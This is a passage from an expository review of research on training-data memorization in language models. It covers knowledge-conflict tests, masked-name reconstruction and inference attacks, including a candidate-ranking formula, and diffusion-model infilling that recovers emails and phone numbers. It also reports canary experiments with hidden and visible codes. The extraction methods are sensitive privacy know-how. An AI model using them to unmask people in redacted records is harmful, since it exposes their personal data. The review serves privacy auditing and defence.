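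Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on the passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) points out that automatic replacement can produce nonsense, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" as the opponent of a football team. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and reports that models gave memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages, and that they followed the passage 96% of the time when they had a single fluent one that contradicted the memorized answer.

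Newer models still have trouble setting aside what they learned in training. In *Task Matters* (2025), researchers told models to ignore their own beliefs and rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2 was still about 31 points less accurate when the passage contained an implausible contradiction than when it contained none.

A model that has memorized the original answer but follows the altered passage looks the same in this test as one that has memorized nothing. The choice of questions also favours well-known facts. *FIDES* (2026) created contradictions, such as a passage giving helium an atomic number of 1, and kept only cases where the model could answer the original question without a passage. This is a sensible way to study conflicts between a passage and stored knowledge, but the model could have learned helium's atomic number from many different training documents.

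### Taking the passage away

Removing the whole passage leaves no competing answer in the prompt. *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on question-answer pairs for two or three epochs, then asked it training questions again without a passage. The model gave the exact trained answer to 12–13% of questions from one dataset and 5–6% from Natural Questions. These rates include any questions GPT-2 could already answer before fine-tuning.

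The same problem affects tests of larger models. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the long passages from several question-answering benchmarks, and GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 35% of questions in 2WikiMQA and 41% in HotpotQA. The researchers treat this as a sign that the benchmarks had leaked into training data. That may be true, but a model could also learn many of the answers from ordinary encyclopedia entries.

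Fang and colleagues' two other tests kept the passage and changed the question. Rewording the questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 2WikiMQA from 83% to 50%, possibly because the model depended on the familiar wording. But rewording raised Phi-4's accuracy from 63% to 80%. When they altered HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time. Since that answer was still in the passage, the model may have copied it.

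Benchmark designers also remove passages to filter out questions that models can answer without them, regardless of where the answers come from. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, put 1,604 questions to three models without the files and discarded the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. In *SpecRead* (2026), a small model called Ministral-3B scored 0% on one type of question about hardware specifications without the excerpt, and 30% on another. The specifications come from an open-source chip project, so public availability alone does not make a text easy to recall, though the sample was small.

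*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on anonymised text with ordinary versions, which gives some idea of how much these scores depend on stored facts. Without the passages, the ordinary models answered 11–40% of questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test, while those trained on anonymised text answered 0.4–1.9%. Most of the ordinary models' success therefore depended on details that anonymisation removes. But anonymisation changes the whole training collection, so the comparison can't connect an answer to one document.

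### Text tests with proper controls

Few text studies both remove a passage and include a control that can isolate particular training documents. One way to build such a test is to invent the facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about made-up events, along with questions about them. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question with and without the relevant document. The researchers used only the questions it could not answer without the document, and held back the documents about some events from training as a control.

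Other models became better at answering the questions without the documents after being fine-tuned on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the improvement may come from learning the general character of the fictional material rather than individual facts. Each event also appears in several documents, so the result is about facts repeated in different wordings, and is weaker evidence about a fact that appears once, such as a phone number on a single page.

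Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the erased-page test in *TRAP*. They generated dossiers of emails, interview notes and forms for almost 4,800 fictional job applicants. During training, the prompt contained the dossier, the applicant's name and an application number, and the model had to fill in a missing detail. At test time, the researchers dropped the dossier and kept the rest of the prompt. They trained one model on each half of the training applicants, so each served as the control for the other. They also held back 400 more applicants whom neither model saw.

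In one version, the missing detail was a portal number that an unstated rule determined from six facts in the dossier. When the rule was easy, the models learned to work out the number and memorized very little. When it was too hard to learn, they could reduce the loss only by associating each portal number with a name and application number. With one of the hard rules, models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters eventually reproduced exactly 15–20% of the portal numbers of applicants in their training data. The comparison models produced none of those numbers, and no model produced a correct one for an unseen applicant.

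This is strong evidence of recall, but it took up to 150 training passes over data on 1,000 applicants. Exact recall appeared only when training continued past the point of lowest loss on held-out data, where developers often stop, though weaker traces can form earlier. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also attached made-up patient identifiers to published medical cases, trained models to diagnose each case, and then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. They scored how well the models' probabilities separated trained diagnoses from unseen ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

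With only 20 training cases, and training stopped at the lowest held-out loss, the average score rose from about 0.3 for a model with 70 million parameters to about 0.8 for models with at least 410 million. With so few cases, chance can produce scores of up to about 0.26. With 2,000 cases, the scores stayed low for models of up to 410 million parameters. These scores show that the weights held information about the pairing, but they don't measure how often a user would get the right diagnosis.

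Schwarzschild and colleagues ran similar tests with planted codes, hiding or swapping the code at test time to separate copying from recall.

### How much does the tester already need to know?

In the main experiment by Pinto and colleagues, the tester has the training page with only the answer missing and knows the exact wording of the training question. The researchers call this a worst case, but a plausible one. For example, someone might have a redacted copy of a letter or be able to reconstruct most of a standard form. The wording of the question is harder to get if the fine-tuning data is private. This knowledge matters, since recall fell sharply with a reworded question and further with the wrong page.

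An outsider also has to recognise a correct answer. The researchers could count 63 successes because they had the answers, but someone with one redacted page would see only a plausible name or number, and a wrong answer could look just as plausible. At full resolution, the chance that Donut had memorized the answer for a randomly chosen canary was about 1.4%. The outsider would need another way to check the answer, such as calling a phone number. Pinto and colleagues could nearly eliminate the leakage by also training the models to reply that an erased answer was not present.

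A developer auditing its own model has the page, the question and the answer, so none of these obstacles apply. But the count still depends on the prompt. Pinto and colleagues note that changing the prompt changes which answers the model reveals, sometimes including ones the original prompt did not, so an audit that tries only the exact training question can miss some of what the model has memorized.

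## Can a model restore names and other details masked out of a text?

A court may publish a judgment with the parties' names masked, or a company may release emails without the addresses and phone numbers. If a model was trained on the full text, someone with the masked copy can try to use the model to fill the gaps. How often this works depends on how much of the surrounding text the method uses and where the list of possible answers comes from.

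### What the tester knows in advance

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) distinguished three tasks in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. In all three, the tester can submit prompts and see the probability of each possible next token, but can't inspect the model's weights.

Extraction, as the researchers call it, is the task that needs the least prior knowledge. The tester has no training text and collects any personal data the model generates. In reconstruction, the tester has a sentence from the training data with a detail masked, such as "John Doe lives in [city], England", and has to work out what is missing. In inference, the tester has both a masked sentence and a list of candidates, such as London and Liverpool, that includes the right answer.

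The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on European Court of Human Rights judgments, the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. Most of their tests were on people's names.

With no prior knowledge, they obtained many real names but learned little about the people. They generated 15,000 samples from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) fine-tuned on the court cases. The samples included 23% of the names in the training data, and 30% of the names in the samples came from that data. For the emails, the figures were 7% and 35%. A name alone reveals only that the person appears in the collection, although in a set of cancer patients' records that would disclose a diagnosis. Reconstruction and inference reveal more because they connect a name with a particular statement.

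### Using the words after the gap

GPT-2, like most language models, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. In the invented sentence "The nurse treated [name] for a broken wrist in Leeds", the model can use only "The nurse treated" to predict the name, and thousands of names would fit. An earlier method had this limitation because it took the most probable continuation of the prefix.

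A left-to-right model can still make use of the later words if the tester puts a name in the gap and has the model score the complete sentence. For a prefix s, a candidate c and a suffix t, the probability of the sentence is

P(s, c, t) = P(s) · P(c | s) · P(t | s, c)

The last factor is the probability of the words after the gap, given that name. If the weights hold information about the original sentence, the right name should make the rest of it more probable. Lukas and colleagues compare candidates by perplexity, which for a sentence of n tokens is

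perplexity = P(s, c, t)^(−1/n)

so a lower perplexity means a more probable sentence. Suppose that each word in the example is one token, so n is 10, and that P(s) is 10⁻⁵. The table gives invented probabilities for three names.

| Name | Probability after "The nurse treated" | Probability of the remaining words | Perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 46.8 |
| Jones | 1% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 50.1 |
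| Varga | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | 31.6 |

Going by the prefix alone, the model would choose Smith, which is 20 times as probable as Varga. But the remaining words are 1,000 times as probable after Varga as after Smith. The sentence with Varga is therefore 50 times as probable overall as the one with Smith, and has the lowest perplexity. This would not prove that the model recalled the name from its training data, because any competent model would prefer Varga if the sentence went on to mention the address varga@example.com.

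To get candidates for a reconstruction test, Lukas and colleagues sampled 64 continuations of the prefix from the fine-tuned model and used name-recognition software to pick out the names. They then inserted each name into the gap. If the sentence had other gaps, a public model called RoBERTa filled those first. This method can miss the right name because the candidates still depend on the prefix alone. If Varga had a probability of 0.1%, it would have only about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 samples. The researchers also sampled from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a rarer name might never appear.

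### How often the right name came back

The table shows how often the researchers found the right name with GPT-2 Large.

| Training data | Reconstruction, prefix only | Reconstruction, whole sentence | Inference, 100 candidates | Inference, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 5.8% | 18.3% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| Enron emails | 1.8% | 12.7% | 50.5% | 34.1% |
| Health reviews | 0.7% | 1.7% | 28.3% | 15.6% |

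Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 0.2% with 500. The large gap between reconstruction and inference suggests that the main difficulty is including the right name among the candidates. When the right name was among the candidates sampled for the Enron emails, the method chose it about 70% of the time. Someone who already has a staff directory or a list of patients is therefore much better able to recover a masked name than someone with only the masked text. When the researchers fine-tuned with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any one record, reconstruction fell below 1%.

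Lukas and colleagues left out every name that GPT-2 could already predict before fine-tuning. This excludes the names of famous people and names that the rest of the sentence gives away, but it can also exclude real leaks. If a private record named a former president as a patient, GPT-2 might guess the name without fine-tuning, but the diagnosis would still be sensitive.

The exclusion doesn't remove everything a model could guess. Each name in the Enron data appears about 12 times on average, and fine-tuning also teaches a model which names are common, so it might correctly guess a frequent name in an email it had never seen. To measure this, a tester would need matched controls, in this case masked emails from the same company that were not in the fine-tuning data.

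Some evidence indicates that recall contributed. The researchers gave each sentence a memorization score by comparing its perplexity under the fine-tuned model with its perplexity under models trained on other samples of similar text. Reconstruction succeeded more often on sentences with high scores. There would be little reason to expect this if the model were only guessing common names.

### Getting better candidates

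*R.R* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025), short for "Recollect and Rank", improved the list of candidates. Its method gives the fine-tuned model the whole masked passage and has it write the passage out again with the gaps filled, so the model can use the words on both sides of a gap when it proposes an answer. The researchers repeat this 40 times and use software to collect the names, dates, places and other details that the model supplies.

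They rank the candidates by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, the public model from which fine-tuning started. A common answer such as London may have a low loss simply because both models find it plausible. With L(c) for the fine-tuned model's average loss from the gap onwards and L₀(c) for the base model's, the score is

score(c) = L(c) / (L₀(c) + b) − 1

and the lowest score wins. The constant b, which the researchers choose for each model, controls how much the comparison matters. Suppose London has a loss of 2.0 after fine-tuning and 2.2 before, while Ghent has 2.1 and 3.5. The fine-tuned model slightly prefers London, but fine-tuning made a much bigger difference to Ghent. With b = 2, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, London scores −0.52 and Ghent −0.62, so the method picks Ghent.

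Meng and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models for three passes over each of three collections: the court cases, the Enron emails, and LLM-PC, a set of 1,500 synthetic texts from a 2024 privacy competition. The table gives the share of masked details that Llama 3.1 8B restored correctly with its top choice.

| Training data | Prefix only | Method of Lukas and colleagues | R.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
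| Court cases | 13.5% | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Enron emails | 19.0% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| LLM-PC | 8.3% | 11.7% | 28.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the better candidates. When the researchers kept their candidates but ranked them by the fine-tuned model's loss alone, accuracy was 25.6%, 33.0% and 28.6%, less than half a percentage point lower in each case. The method therefore worked almost as well without the base model, which takes extra computing power to run and which an outsider may not be able to identify.

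Scoring the whole sentence had helped a lot with GPT-2, but it barely helped here on the court cases and emails. Meng and colleagues found that repeated sampling from the prefix produced much the same candidates each time, leaving few distinct ones to rank. The two studies also tested different things, since Lukas and colleagues looked only at names and excluded those the base model could predict.

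Meng and colleagues counted every correct answer, including any that the base model could have guessed, so R.R.'s accuracy is not a rate of recall. They also accepted an answer if it contained the true detail. The method did best on places and worse on people's names. The researchers suspect that this is because the number of places is limited and big cities such as New York are easy to guess. Accuracy generally rose with passage length. On the court cases, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 23% for passages of 50–100 words and 35% for those of 150–200 words, but a longer passage gives the model more clues for inferring a detail as well as more cues for recalling it.

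### Names missing from novels

Researchers have also used masked names to investigate models whose training data is secret. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen in training. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They masked the name and asked the model to supply it. They called this a name cloze, after the fill-in-the-blank exercises, known as cloze tests, used in language teaching.

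The researchers designed the passages so that the name would be almost impossible to work out. One of them tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 restored 98% of the masked names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter novel and 57% in *1984*, but it averaged 2% on English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain.

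BERT, an older Google model, was a useful check because researchers can inspect some of its training data. It scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Chang and colleagues then found the novel in BookCorpus, one of the collections used to train BERT.

A model can restore a name correctly without having memorized the passage. It may identify *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the style and answer "Alice" because she is the main character. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) reduced this problem by sampling a more balanced mix of characters from 20 well-known novels. GPT-4o still restored 38.6% of the names in the English originals. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which the models were probably not trained on. This supports the view that success in fiction depends on the training data including something about the book.

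Two other results suggest the model does not need the exact passage to restore a name. The researchers machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, for which they could find no existing translations of the books. GPT-4o still restored 6.3% of the names. Shuffling the words of the English passages lowered the models' average accuracy by 11.7 points, but they still got some names right. A model could also learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that the model knows the book than that it has memorized a particular sentence.

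The test worked much less well outside fiction. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tried it on about 100 scientific preprints from late 2020, which the models had probably trained on, and about 100 that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o restored the name in 61% of the older papers and 50% of the newer ones. With so few papers, the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance. Treating every correct name as a sign of training would have misclassified half of the newer papers.

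On Wikipedia, GPT-4o restored 80% of the names in both the old and the new passages. This comparison is less informative because the new passages came from later versions of the same articles, and the model may have trained on earlier versions with the same facts. Passages in both collections were about 500 characters long and could contain several names, which gave the models clues that Chang and colleagues had deliberately removed from their test on novels. Letters, court judgments and emails are also full of such clues, so restoring masked names in them is more like this test than the one on novels.

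### 483 real personal details

The studies by Lukas and Meng measured what models pick up from fine-tuning. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, looked at pretraining. They used the Pythia models, whose training collection, the Pile, is public. They searched the Pile with software for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network), then checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine details. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and let it continue by greedy decoding.

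Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model's rates varied widely by type of detail.

| Type of detail | Number tested | Reproduced by Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 42 (19.6%) |
| IP address | 127 | 18 (14.2%) |
| Phone number | 61 | 2 (3.3%) |
| Phone number with +1 country code | 81 | 4 (4.9%) |

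The phone results include only six correct numbers, too few to show whether larger models reveal more of them. The trend is clearer for email addresses, where the rate rose from 2.3% for the smallest model to 19.6% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, then stayed the same at 6.9 billion.

The study did not include a comparison set of details the model had never seen in training. The text before an email address often includes the owner's name or employer, and may even contain the address itself. Luo and colleagues set aside prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer in their multilingual tests, but Subramani and colleagues did not. The 13.6% is therefore the rate at which the model reveals correct details, which matters to the people concerned, but an unknown share of those details was copied or inferred from the prompt. Phone numbers are harder to infer from a name, which may be one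 reason their rate is so much lower.

Subramani and colleagues also scored partial matches from 0 to 1 by how many characters a tester would have to change. With a prefix of only 10 tokens, Pythia 6.9B averaged 0.34. This is weak evidence of memorization, since a model can get part of the score by guessing a common ending such as ".com".

### Models that read both sides of a gap

Some newer models fill gaps directly. A diffusion language model trains on text in which the software has masked a random share of the tokens, and it learns to predict the missing tokens from all the visible ones, whether they come before or after. To write new text, it starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps. Its training loss resembles the ordinary one but covers only the masked positions:

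L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

where the sum runs over the masked tokens, t is the share of the text that is masked, and E is the average over texts and random masks. A redacted document looks very much like one of the model's training exercises.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for five passes over 10,000 Enron emails. They then masked the email addresses or phone numbers and left the surrounding text visible. After fine-tuning, LLaDA restored 40.5% of the email addresses exactly, up from 1.4%, and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 0.3%. Dream restored 10.8% of the email addresses and 35.8% of the phone numbers. If up to two wrong tokens are allowed, LLaDA's rates rise to 47.3% for email addresses and 41.3% for phone numbers, and these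 near matches can still be useful to someone who can try the remaining possibilities.

Wang and Asokan take the increase after fine-tuning as confirmation that the models recovered real training strings. That is probably true of many of the phone numbers. But fine-tuning on Enron emails also teaches a model how the company formed its addresses, which would help it guess addresses it had never seen. The test also uses one mask for each missing token, which reveals the length of the answer more precisely than a black bar on a printed page would.

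The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, on the same task to compare the two kinds of model. The table shows how many email addresses each model restored. For the middle column, the researchers sampled 16 candidates from the prefix and ranked them inside the whole text, as Lukas and colleagues had done.

| Model | Text before the gap only | Candidates ranked in the whole text | Direct gap filling |
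|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 35.9% | 49.9% | Not available |
| LLaDA-8B | 16.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| Dream-7B | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

Given only the text before a gap, the diffusion models leaked much less than LLaMA. They leaked much more when given the text on both sides, so a test that uses only the preceding text seriously underestimates what they can reveal. LLaMA with ranked candidates still restored the most, so the ability to use text on both sides doesn't make diffusion models the greater risk overall.

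The position of the visible text matters even when the amount stays the same. In another test, Wang and Asokan showed LLaDA 50 tokens of a 100-token snippet. The model recovered 2.0% of the missing email addresses when those tokens came first and 6.3% when they were split between the beginning and the end.

Luo, Yu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). They trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, then fine-tuned both for one pass over the Enron emails. They tested 3,000 email addresses, prompting with only the text before each address and removing prompts that contained another address. They counted an address as recovered if the model had at least an even chance of producing it within 10,000 attempts. The left-to-right model recovered 213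 addresses and the diffusion model 16. They suggest that random masking makes it harder for a model to learn long unbroken strings.

The number of steps also affects recovery. Suppose the missing name is equally likely to be Ana Ruiz or Tom Berg. A model that fills in both words at once samples each separately, so it produces "Ana Ruiz" only a quarter of the time and often mixes the two names. If it fills in one word first, it can use that word to choose the other, so it produces "Ana Ruiz" half the time. In Luo and colleagues' diffusion study, LLaDA-8B recovered 9 of the 3,000 addresses when it filled all the gaps in one step, and 179 when it filled one token at a time. Developers often use fewer steps to make these models faster, which would also reduce this kind of leakage.

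A gap can also be at the beginning of a text. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the diffusion models on 10,000 exchanges between a user and a chatbot. They then tested the models on exchanges in which the message and the reply were each at most 100 tokens long, showing them only the reply. LLaDA reproduced the user's whole message in 3.4% of cases and Dream in 1.8%. A left-to-right model can still score a list of possible messages by how probable each one makes the reply, so the researchers go too far when they describe this as a leak that such models can't have. Unlike ordinary chatbot fine-tuning, their training graded the models on predicting the user's message as well as the reply.

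## Does it matter whether the secret was visible in the input during training?

Ordinary chatbot fine-tuning grades a model only on its reply. A personal detail in that reply may also be in the user's message, as when someone asks for a polished version of an email that contains their phone number. If it isn't, the model has to produce the detail without being able to copy it. For random codes, this difference strongly affected memorization. Models that had to produce a code without seeing it in the input often memorized it within 4 to 32 repetitions, while models that could copy the code during training showed almost no sign of having memorized it, even after hundreds of repetitions.

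### Three versions of one training record

The most direct evidence comes from a study that Schwarzschild and colleagues published in October 2026. They planted canaries in fine-tuning data, each pairing a record, such as an email from an invented sender, with a random code. The training target always included the code, so the loss always covered it, and only the input varied. The input contained the code itself in the visible version, a redaction mark in its place in the hidden version, and a disguised form of the code in the encoded version.

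The researchers disguised four-digit codes in two ways. One wrote the code as a single binary number, so 2893 became 00101101001101. The other added to each digit the one before it, kept only the last digit of the sum, and replaced the result with a fruit, from "apple" for 0 to "mango" for 9. In 2893, the 2 has no digit before it and becomes "cherry", while the 8 becomes "apple" because 8 + 2 = 10. The full code is "cherry apple kiwi cherry". Both disguises preserve the code, but a model has to learn how to undo them.

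After training, the researchers gave each model the same inputs again with the code hidden, to test recall. They also swapped in a different code to see whether the model would copy it or recall the original. Repetition, timing and the presence of other canaries also affect the scores, so the researchers matched these across versions.

### Visible codes and hidden codes

The study's tasks included Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' queries by topic, and TAT-QA, in which it answers questions about financial tables and the text around them. In both, the canary's code was a four-digit request reference. In a third task, the model was given a Windows screenshot and had to type a longer code, such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. The table gives median exposure in bits, always with the code hidden at test time.

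| Task and model | Code visible in training | Code hidden in training | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 | 13.29 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 | 13.29 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 | 14.29 |

A code that a model has never seen typically scores about 1 bit. For models fine-tuned without any canaries, the median score was 0.98 bits on Banking77 and 1.10 bits on the screenshots. The visible codes therefore scored at or close to chance.

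The contrast is sharpest on TAT-QA, the question-answering task. When the references were visible during training, 32 canaries appeared 512 times each and made up about 62% of the training examples. Qwen3-14B copied every visible reference, including those the researchers had swapped in, but could not recall the originals. When training hid the references, median exposure rose from 2.46 after 16 appearances to the maximum after 32. After 64, the true reference ranked first for every canary in all three runs, and greedy decoding reproduced all of them. In a run without canaries, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the financial questions from 21.8% to 70.4%, which shows that it also taught the model the intended task.

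However, the secret in these records was a reference number that the researchers had added, not the answer to the financial question. They didn't test whether the model could answer a training question without the table. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an arbitrary detail in a question-answering record, but weaker evidence about the answers.

The swapped codes confirm that the models trained on visible codes were copying. On Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B output the new code every time. On the screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time and never gave the original. The email-rewriting task showed the same difference between hidden and visible codes in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After 64 appearances, every model trained on hidden codes reproduced all 64, and no model trained on visible codes reproduced any.

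A maximum median score means only that at least half of the codes ranked first. After eight appearances with hidden codes, the four models in the screenshot task ranked 28% to 99.5% of the true codes first but produced only 0% to 64% of them. The ranking also covered only 20,000 of about 8.8 trillion possible codes. Producing the exact code is much stronger evidence than ranking it first, and by 128 appearances all four models produced every code.

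Schwarzschild and colleagues caution against treating the low scores for visible codes as a privacy guarantee. The secrets in their experiments were artificial, and they used a limited set of prompts, so another prompt might recover something that theirs did not.

### Why copying leaves little to memorize

The loss offers a simple explanation. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from the study. Suppose a four-digit code takes up four tokens, one per digit. With the code hidden, an untrained model can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, so the loss on the code is

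−4 ln(1/10) = 4 ln 10 ≈ 9.2

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. With the code visible, a model that copies well might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, and the loss is

−4 ln(0.99) ≈ 0.04

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much the adjustment would reduce the loss. The model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss changes with the correct token's score at a rate of p − 1, where p is that token's probability. The rate is −0.9 for a hidden digit with a probability of 0.1, and −0.01 for a visible digit with a probability of 0.99, so the gradient on the score is 90 times as large for the hidden digit.

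Even the remaining 0.04 nats of loss need not lead to memorization. The model can reduce this loss by copying more reliably, which helps with every visible code at once, while associating one sender with one code helps only with that sender's record. When the codes are hidden, no rule connects the sender to the digits, so only a learned association can bring the loss much below 9.2 nats.

The assumption that models start out as good copiers is realistic here, because Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B copied all 256 test codes into the required format before any fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a randomly initialised model, which has not yet learned to copy, might memorize even visible codes.

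Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found similar results with different data. In one experiment, they asked models for each fictional job applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that did not appear in the dossier. They mixed 20 such records into a training set of 2,000. A model with 160 million parameters gave the 20 trained numbers higher probabilities than unseen ones, with almost perfect separation, even though they stopped training at the lowest held-out loss. Their portal-number experiment is also consistent with this, since models memorized little when they could work out the number with an easy rule.

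Incomplete scrubbing can therefore backfire. If a developer masks phone numbers in users' messages but leaves them in the replies used as training targets, the model learns to memorize the numbers instead of harmlessly copying them from the messages.

### Codes that are present but hard to decode

If the explanation is right, exposure for a disguised code should fall between the two extremes. The input contains everything the model needs, but the model can't use it at first, so the loss starts high. In most of the experiments, exposure did fall in between. The table shows one comparison on the screenshots, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw each canary four times and had the decoding rules in its instructions.

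| How the training screenshot displayed the code | Median exposure with the code hidden |
|---|---|
| As plain characters | 1.2 |
| As fruits, one for each character | 1.7 |
| In binary | 6.2 |
| As fruits that also depend on the preceding character | 6.9 |
| Not at all | 14.3 |

Combining simple operations had a similar effect. Reversing the order of the characters barely raised exposure above the level for plain copying. Shifting every character four places along the alphabet or number line raised it to 3.05, and doing both raised it to 8.76.

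Median exposure also differed a lot between models. After 128 appearances in binary, it was 2.71 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 14.29, the maximum, for InternVL3-8B. The researchers conjecture that more capable models rely more on the disguised code and less on the rest of the record. But the models also differed in design and training settings, so this comparison can't test the idea.

High exposure rarely led to exact recovery. In the email task, models trained on disguised codes reproduced none of them when the disguised code was missing from the prompt, even after 64 appearances in training. In the binary screenshot experiment, one attempt in several thousand succeeded.

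Despite those failures, the models had memorized specific codes. With the disguised code in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B recovered all 64 email codes from training. When tested on 256 codes that were not in the fine-tuning data, neither model decoded any of the binary ones, and they decoded only four and five of the fruit ones. Both models could usually copy the same new codes when they were written as ordinary digits, so the output format was not the obstacle.

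The models had evidently learned only part of the decoding rule, since they usually got the first digit of a new code right but got the last digit right only slightly more often than chance. For the codes from training, they must have relied largely on stored pairs of disguised and plain codes. Those pairs count as memorization, but a test that hides the disguised code can miss them because it removes the cue for recalling the plain code.

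This could matter for pseudonymised records. If the training input contains a pseudonym and the target contains the person's name, a model might learn to translate the pseudonym into the name. This is an extrapolation from artificial codes, but it suggests an audit should test prompts both with and without the pseudonym.

### Personal data that is only in the input

In the cases so far, the secret was part of the training target. Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, examined what happens when personal data appears in the input but not in the target. For instance, a hospital might train a model to draft follow-up plans from patients' letters. The letters name patients and doctors, but the plans don't need to.

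The researchers fine-tuned models on three collections: synthetic financial documents, 2,553 German pathology reports, and 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. For the discharge summaries, they masked all the personal data they had detected in the targets. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in a training document and checked whether it continued with that name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. For the hospital documents, they accepted close matches, such as slightly different spellings.

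Given only the preceding text, Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name from the discharge summaries before fine-tuning and one after. The table shows the results for the easier version for all seven models. A name that a model gets right in several places counts several times in the totals and once among the unique names.

| Model | Total before fine-tuning | Total after | Unique names before | Unique names after |
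|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 | 22 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 41 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 | 24 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 | 44 | 36 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 | 12 | 19 |

Fine-tuning raised the total in the four smallest models and lowered it in the three largest. The number of unique names rose in only three of the seven. The jump in the total from 25 to 91 for Llama 3.2 1B is unusual. Training with four other random seeds gave totals between 29 and 36, with 12 to 15 unique names. The fine-tuned versions repeated some names more often than the original model did, but they did not reveal more people.

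The other collections gave mixed results too. On the financial documents, correct names rose from 3,402 to 3,601 while unique names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. Szep and colleagues report that correct company names fell from 3,092 to 2,892, although they also write that fine-tuning increased leakage of every type of personal data in this collection. On the pathology reports, no model produced the right name at the right place under greedy decoding. On the discharge summaries, the total across all types of personal data without the first-letter hint fell from 2,148 to 1,378, mainly because the fine-tuned model generated far fewer correct postcodes.

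The researchers also counted any output that matched a name anywhere in the discharge summaries. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B produced 1,940 matches, with 719 unique names. After fine-tuning, the five seeds produced between 376 and 2,925 matches, with 343 to 2,014 unique names. Many of these could be common German surnames that came up by chance. Similar letters held out of training would be a better control.

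These results are evidence that fine-tuned models can output personal data that was only in their training inputs, but much weaker evidence that the models learned that data from fine-tuning.

They are also hard to compare with the hidden-code experiments, because it is unclear what the loss covered. If it covered the inputs, the names were effectively training targets. The text before a patient's first mention in a letter doesn't contain the name, so the model would have had to predict it without seeing it, much as with a hidden code. If the loss covered only the follow-up plans, training never directly rewarded the model for producing a name.

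Szep and colleagues trained with SFTTrainer but don't specify whether they computed the loss on the full text or only on the completion. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the official guide to the software, SFTTrainer defaults to the completion alone when the data consists of prompts and completions, but can use the full text instead. *SFT Trainer*, another guide to the tool, states that the loss covers everything when the data is plain text. Either is therefore possible, depending on how the researchers formatted their data.

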